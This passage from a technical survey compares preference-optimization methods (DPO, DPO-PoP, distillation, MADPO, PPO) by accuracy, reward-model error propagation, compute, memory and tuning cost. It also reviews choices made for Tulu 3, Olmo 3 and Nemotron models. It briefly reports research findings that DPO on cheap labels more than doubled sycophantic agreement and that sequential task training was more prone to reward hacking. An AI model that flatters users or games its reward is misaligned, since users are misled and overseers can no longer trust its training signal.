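A version that also divides each log-ratio by the response's length beat DPO in 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, counting ties as half a win. The policy was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the judge was a Skywork reward model. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, this version's length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO. The strengths, the scale and the length correction all changed together, so the gain can't be credited to the scale alone.

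### Preferences over preferences

Annotators may use numerical ratings inconsistently, even when they agree on which response is better. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler judgment, in which the annotator sees two preference pairs, possibly with different prompts, and says which pair shows the stronger preference.

Their method, DPO-PoP, requires the stronger pair's implicit margin to exceed the weaker one's. With $m_s$ and $m_w$ for the two margins, the loss is

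$$-\log\sigma\big(m_s-\text{clip}(m_w)\big).$$

The clipping keeps $m_w$ between 0 and 10, and training treats $m_w$ as a constant. Otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. A slowly updated copy of the policy supplies $m_w$, so it doesn't jump between steps.

Suppose the stronger pair has a margin of 0.4 and the weaker one 3. DPO would put a weight of 0.40 on the stronger pair, while DPO-PoP would put 0.93 on it because the margins are in the wrong order. If the margins were swapped, the weights would be nearly the same, at 0.05 for DPO and 0.07 for DPO-PoP. As in β-DPO, the reference point is a margin that training changes, but in DPO-PoP it only sets a minimum, so it can't reverse the direction of the update.

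Chittepu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing comparisons. In random sampling, they match preference pairs at random, so strong preferences are more often the stronger of the two. The strongest tenth fill that role in 19% of comparisons and the weakest tenth in 1%. In iterative sampling, they match each preference with weaker ones, so all preferences fill the role about equally often. The table shows results in per cent for Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, whose scores determined which preference was stronger. One baseline used the score differences directly as offsets in the DPO loss. The win rates are against DPO, with UltraRM, an explicit reward model, as the judge.

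| Training | Accuracy on test pairs | RewardBench | Win rate over DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – | 11.7 |
| DPO with score differences | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

Iterative sampling ranked the test pairs far more accurately but produced the worse of the two policies. It got more weak preferences right but more strong ones wrong. Accuracy weights these errors equally, but misjudging a strong preference harms a policy more than misjudging a weak one.

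Random sampling did slightly better than the exact score differences its labels came from. This is surprising because the labels contain less information. They may help by discarding the scale of the scores, which may not match log odds. UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it isn't an independent judge.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the strength of preferences drawn from a sample of 5,000. DPO-PoP then won 62.2% of comparisons with DPO, while the method using score differences won 56.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO-PoP reached 11.1% and the score-difference method 10.4%, a gap within the error bars, while DPO reached 7.7%. Chittepu and colleagues did not test human annotators, so it is unknown whether people find these comparisons easy.

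### How errors in the reward model reach the policy

An error in an explicit margin affects these methods very differently. Suppose the reward model overstates one pair's margin by 1, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Method | Effect of the error |
|---|---|
| DPO | None |
| Squared distillation, or RPO with $\eta=1$ | The target margin rises by 1 and the target log-ratio gap by 10 |
| β-DPO with an explicit margin for each pair, $\alpha=0.6$ | That pair's β rises by 60% of $\beta_0$ |
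| β-DPO with an explicit margin for each batch, $\alpha=0.6$ | The β of all 64 pairs rises by 0.9% of $\beta_0$ |
| MADPO below the threshold, $c=4$ | The target margin rises by 3 |
| MADPO well above the threshold | The target margin changes by less than 0.7 |
| Preferences over preferences | None, unless the error changes which preference looks stronger |

Below the threshold, MADPO's weights make the best implicit margin $h^*+(c-1)h$, where $h^*$ is the true margin of the labels and $h$ is the reward model's margin. With a true margin of 0.4 and $c=4$, a perfect reward model gives a target of 1.6. If the reward model's margin is −0.6 instead, the target is −1.4, and the policy learns the wrong preference. Distillation would also get the direction wrong, but with a target of −0.6. When a pair has only one label, MADPO's weight can make training ignore that label but can't reverse it.

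Rho proves a bound on how much reward-model error can change the loss and presents it as a guarantee of robustness. The bound contains a factor of roughly $e^{4a}$, where $a$ is the largest reward the model can give. Margins above 7 require $a$ to be more than 3.5, which makes the factor over a million. Part of the bound also doesn't shrink with more data. The weights always lie between 0 and 2, which already gives a much smaller bound on the change in loss, but neither bound limits the error in the policy.

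Ranking accuracy may not reveal errors in the size of the margins. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and a random 30% of the labels are flipped. The observed preference falls to 62% and the best-fitting margin drops from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still ranks above B. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports this pattern in experiments on Anthropic's data, where swapping labels reduced the average margin much faster than accuracy. For a small DeBERTa model, the margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for Gemma 2 2B, when about 33% were.

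When margins shrink, distillation keeps the policy closer to the reference, which is reasonable if the labels are unreliable. MADPO treats the same pairs as subtle and raises $c$, which partly undoes this caution. Shrinking all the margins together doesn't change the order of the pairs, so preferences over preferences would hardly be affected.

Bad labels can also bias a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which left them with no information. β-DPO's moving threshold removes any amount that a reward model adds equally to every margin. But a bias towards length adds more to some pairs' margins than to others, and it reaches the policy through the target in distillation and through the weights in MADPO.

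## What each route costs

Every method that uses an explicit margin requires someone to train and run a reward model. This takes compute for training, memory, compute for scoring new responses, and extra runs to find good settings. These requirements don't always rise together. For example, scoring the preference pairs before policy training begins adds compute but hardly any memory.

### Training compute

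Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a forward pass, which runs the model without training it, takes 2.

Suppose a team has a 7-billion-parameter policy and 60,000 preference pairs, about as many as UltraFeedback, with 500 tokens in each response. The responses total 60 million tokens, not counting the prompts. DPO trains the policy on them and runs the reference policy over them only once, since the reference probabilities never change and the team can store them. Distillation and RPO also require training a reward model on the same pairs and using it to score them once. The table gives the compute for each route with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, in units of $10^{18}$ FLOP.

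| Work | One value of β | Three values of β |
|---|---|---|
| Training the policy | 2.52 | 7.56 |
| Reference pass | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| **DPO alone** | **3.36** | **8.40** |
| Training the reward model | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| Scoring the pairs | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| **With the reward model** | **6.72** | **11.76** |

Training a separate reward model doubles the compute needed for a single run. The team trains the reward model only once, so trying three values of $\beta$ takes 1.4 times the compute it would take without one, and trying ten values takes 1.13 times. Few teams stop at one run, so "twice the compute" usually overstates the difference.

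The dollar cost is also small at this scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports training the 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, DPO alone would take about 2.9 GPU-hours, or about $6 at the paper's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The reward model would add another $6.

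Real runs take more compute than the estimate. *Tulu 3* (2024), which covers an earlier model family from the same institute, reports that DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model and 271,409 pairs took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours. The estimate gives about 15 GPU-hours if the responses averaged 500 tokens. Prompts account for some of the gap, and software probably accounts for much of it. When Ettinger and colleagues moved supervised fine-tuning to a new codebase, it ran eight times faster, a far larger change than adding or dropping a reward model would make.

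### Memory

PPO normally keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. It trains the policy and the value model and leaves the other two frozen. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy.

A frozen model takes about 2 bytes of memory per parameter. A model in training takes about 16 in a common setup with Adam, because it also needs gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. The totals below are for models with 7 billion parameters and leave out the intermediate results that training also stores.

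| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference policy, reward model | 252 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO guided by precomputed reward scores | Policy | Reference policy, unless stored | 112 to 126 GB |

If the team scores the responses before training, it can save one number per response and unload the reward model, which then adds nothing to peak memory use. The Tülu team also computed and stored the reference probabilities beforehand for its 70-billion-parameter model. It processed chosen and rejected responses separately as well, and the training losses were nearly identical to those of the standard method.

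Measured memory use roughly matches the byte count. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) compares PPO with a method that drops the reward model and freezes the value model. On eight A100 GPUs, PPO used 41.43 GB per GPU and the other method used 27.5 GB, or 34% less. The byte count predicts a 44% reduction, but it leaves out intermediate results, which shrink less. The other method also took half as long per batch.

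A team short of GPU memory can move frozen models to the computer's main memory, but this makes training slower. Huang and colleagues moved the reference policy and reward model this way for their largest PPO runs. In *OR Else* (2026), which tests changes to PPO and GRPO, the GRPO runs repeatedly moved the reward model between GPU and main memory. They used less GPU memory than the PPO runs but took longer. *OR Else* cautions against attributing the lower memory use to GRPO itself, because those runs also had a shorter limit on responses.

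### Scoring new responses

An implicit reward needs no extra training if the team is running DPO anyway, but it takes more compute to use. Scoring a new response requires a forward pass through both the policy and the reference policy, or 4 FLOP per policy parameter per token. An explicit reward model of the same size needs one pass, or 2 FLOP, so it saves 2 FLOP per parameter on each token it scores. Training it takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the savings equal the training compute once it has scored three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

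In the example, this means 180 million tokens, or 360,000 responses. A loop like the one in Dong et al., with 60,000 prompts and at least eight responses to each, would score at least 480,000 responses and pass that point. A team checking only a few thousand responses would stay far below it.

If the reward model is $m$ times the size of the policy, the break-even ratio of scored tokens $S$ to training tokens $T$ is

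$$\frac{S}{T}=\frac{6m}{4-2m}=\frac{3m}{2-m}.$$

| Reward model's parameters | Total compute relative to DPO alone, one β | Three β values | Responses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.14 | 1.06 | 28,000 |
| 3.5 billion | 1.5 | 1.2 | 120,000 |
| 7 billion | 2 | 1.4 | 360,000 |
| 14 billion | 3 | 1.8 | Never |
| 70 billion | 11 | 5 | Never |

A small reward model soon saves more compute than its training used. One at least twice the policy's size never does, so a team would choose it only for the quality of its scores. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares two sizes of reward model that reason in writing before they judge, using each to label pairs for DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The policy scored 53.8% on Arena-Hard with labels from a 7-billion-parameter judge and 55.4% with labels from a 32-billion-parameter judge, but the two confidence intervals overlap.

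The break-even point changes if the policy has just generated the responses being scored. Generation already produces the policy's probability for each token, so a team that records these probabilities needs only the reference model's pass to compute the implicit reward. A separate reward model of the same size also needs one pass per response, so it never saves enough compute to offset its training. The recorded probabilities are slightly off, because generation and training software don't compute quite the same values. Ettinger and colleagues had to correct for this in their reinforcement learning.

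This comparison assumes that the two scores are equally useful, but either the explicit or the implicit reward can be more accurate by several points.

Scoring responses with an elaborate reward can take more compute than any other part of training. This was true for both DPO and GRPO in *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026), which uses a reward that combines several criteria. For DPO, the researchers scored eight responses per query once, then trained on a single pair drawn from them. GRPO scores four new responses every time it reaches a query, so after two visits it has scored as many responses as DPO, and each further visit adds four more.

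### What sampling adds

The estimate so far leaves out generating text, which DPO avoids if the preference pairs already exist. FLOP are a poor guide to the resources generation needs. For PPO with four models of equal size, sampling a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, running the other three models over it takes 6, and training the policy and value models takes 12, for a total of 20. DPO takes 8, so by this count PPO needs two and a half times as many FLOP per token.

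The Tülu team ran PPO and DPO on the same prompts. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many machine-hours. PPO generated 300,000 responses. If the DPO data was about as large as the final dataset and its responses were equally long, the ratio expected from the FLOP count is only 1.4. Most of the remaining tenfold difference probably comes from generation. A model generates tokens one after another, which leaves much of a GPU idle, but in training it can process every token of a response at once.

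*ReDiPPO* (2026) breaks down training time for two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models on mathematics. Adding a value model the size of the policy should raise the FLOPs by about 80%, but it raised the measured time by only 26.8% for the model that answers directly and 21.3% for the one that reasons at length first, presumably because generating the responses takes up so much of the total.

When a model writes long chains of reasoning, generating text takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. Responses in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to generate text and 8 to train, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for text. One extended run took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. A single DPO job for the same model took at most 18 hours on 64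 GPUs, or 1,152 GPU-hours.

Published running times are easy to misread when the hardware differs. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) lists 152 minutes for a DPO run and 29 for a PPO run, but the DPO run used one A40 GPU and the PPO run used four A100s, which are faster.

### Tuning, labels and engineering

DPO has fewer parts than PPO, but it still needs tuning. In early tests on UltraFeedback, the Tülu team tried 11 combinations of method and settings, and only two beat the supervised model's average score of 55.7. Both used length-normalised DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. With one set of values this method scored 57.3, and with another it scored 46.8. Training for one pass over the data instead of three was worth almost four points. (The best $\beta$ was 5, which looks huge next to the usual 0.1. After division by 500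 tokens it is 0.01 per token.)

Good settings also depend on the data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ was best on one mixture of pairs and $2\times10^{-7}$ on another. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a search over four learning rates and two values of $\beta$ for each dataset, and then over four dataset sizes. Training on part of the data was usually slightly better than training on all of it.

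DPO's advantage is that each run takes little compute. The Tülu team's PPO search covered four values of $\beta$ and two warm-up schedules. If each of the eight combinations took 28 hours on two machines, the same machine time would be enough for 112 DPO runs. The team never tuned its reward model, and PPO's average score still came close to DPO's, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO gives better policies when compute is unlimited.

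Labels cost about the same for a separate reward model as for DPO, since both start from preference pairs. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt on four qualities. A cheaper judge might have done nearly as well. When the team trained policies on labels from five different judges, the policies' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3.

Engineering time is harder to estimate. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that matter in reproducing RLHF with PPO, several of them easy to miss. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes token probabilities vary from one pass to the next, so the KL penalty becomes unreliable. If the token that marks the end of a response also serves as padding, the model may never learn to stop writing. This mistake happens in supervised training and would harm a DPO policy too, but DPO has no sampling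 loop or value model to debug. Both routes also require evaluation, which took 10% to 20% of the compute while Ettinger and colleagues developed their 7-billion-parameter recipe.

### What developers chose in 2025 and 2026

The Allen Institute for AI used the same three stages for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks whether an answer is correct. *Tulu 3* gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so neither an explicit reward model nor DPO's implicit reward scores the response. The team chose DPO for general preferences because it was simpler and faster than PPO, and because reward-model benchmarks poorly predict how the final policy performs. It kept PPO for the verifiable tasks, where it still used a reward model's weights to initialize the value model.

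Ettinger and colleagues had a different reason to use DPO for Olmo 3. Further supervised training on answers from Qwen3 32B made their reasoning model worse, but the model improved when they paired those answers with much poorer ones from Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO. The larger model's answer is always the chosen one, so these pairs need no annotator, judge or reward model. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more after DPO than directly after supervised training.

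The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in per cent. The last column comes from the 21-day run.

| Benchmark | Supervised | DPO | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

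DPO brought most of the improvement in coding for a small fraction of the compute. The long RL run helped in mathematics and most of all in instruction following, where a program can check the result. On AlpacaEval it erased all of DPO's gain, although the training included chat prompts. For those prompts, Ettinger and colleagues used a third kind of reward, a score between 0 and 1 from Qwen3 32B prompted to act as a judge. They also dropped the KL penalty, so this stage needed no reference policy.

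Cheap labels can make a model more sycophantic. The DPO data for Olmo 3's chat model included 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs and 125,000 pairs that a GPT model had judged. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the judged pairs alone.

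NVIDIA has moved away from direct methods. Nemotron-4 relied on DPO and RPO, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, then RLHF. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all the tasks together was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in turn, which often made the model worse at some of them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also puts RLHF after the verifiable tasks, to improve instruction following, robustness and interaction quality. Software engineering has a separate stage because its responses take so long to generate. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a single stage of RLVR covers chat and safety as well as mathematics, code and tool use, with 16 responses per prompt.

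When NVIDIA does use a reward model, it can be very large. The RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a generative reward model built on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, about 22 billion of them active for each token. The reward model compares every pair of responses to a prompt. Suppose there are 16 responses of 500 tokens each, and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each of the 120 pairs. Judging the responses to one prompt then takes about $10^{16}$ FLOP, over 90 times what a 7-billion-parameter scalar model would need to score them.
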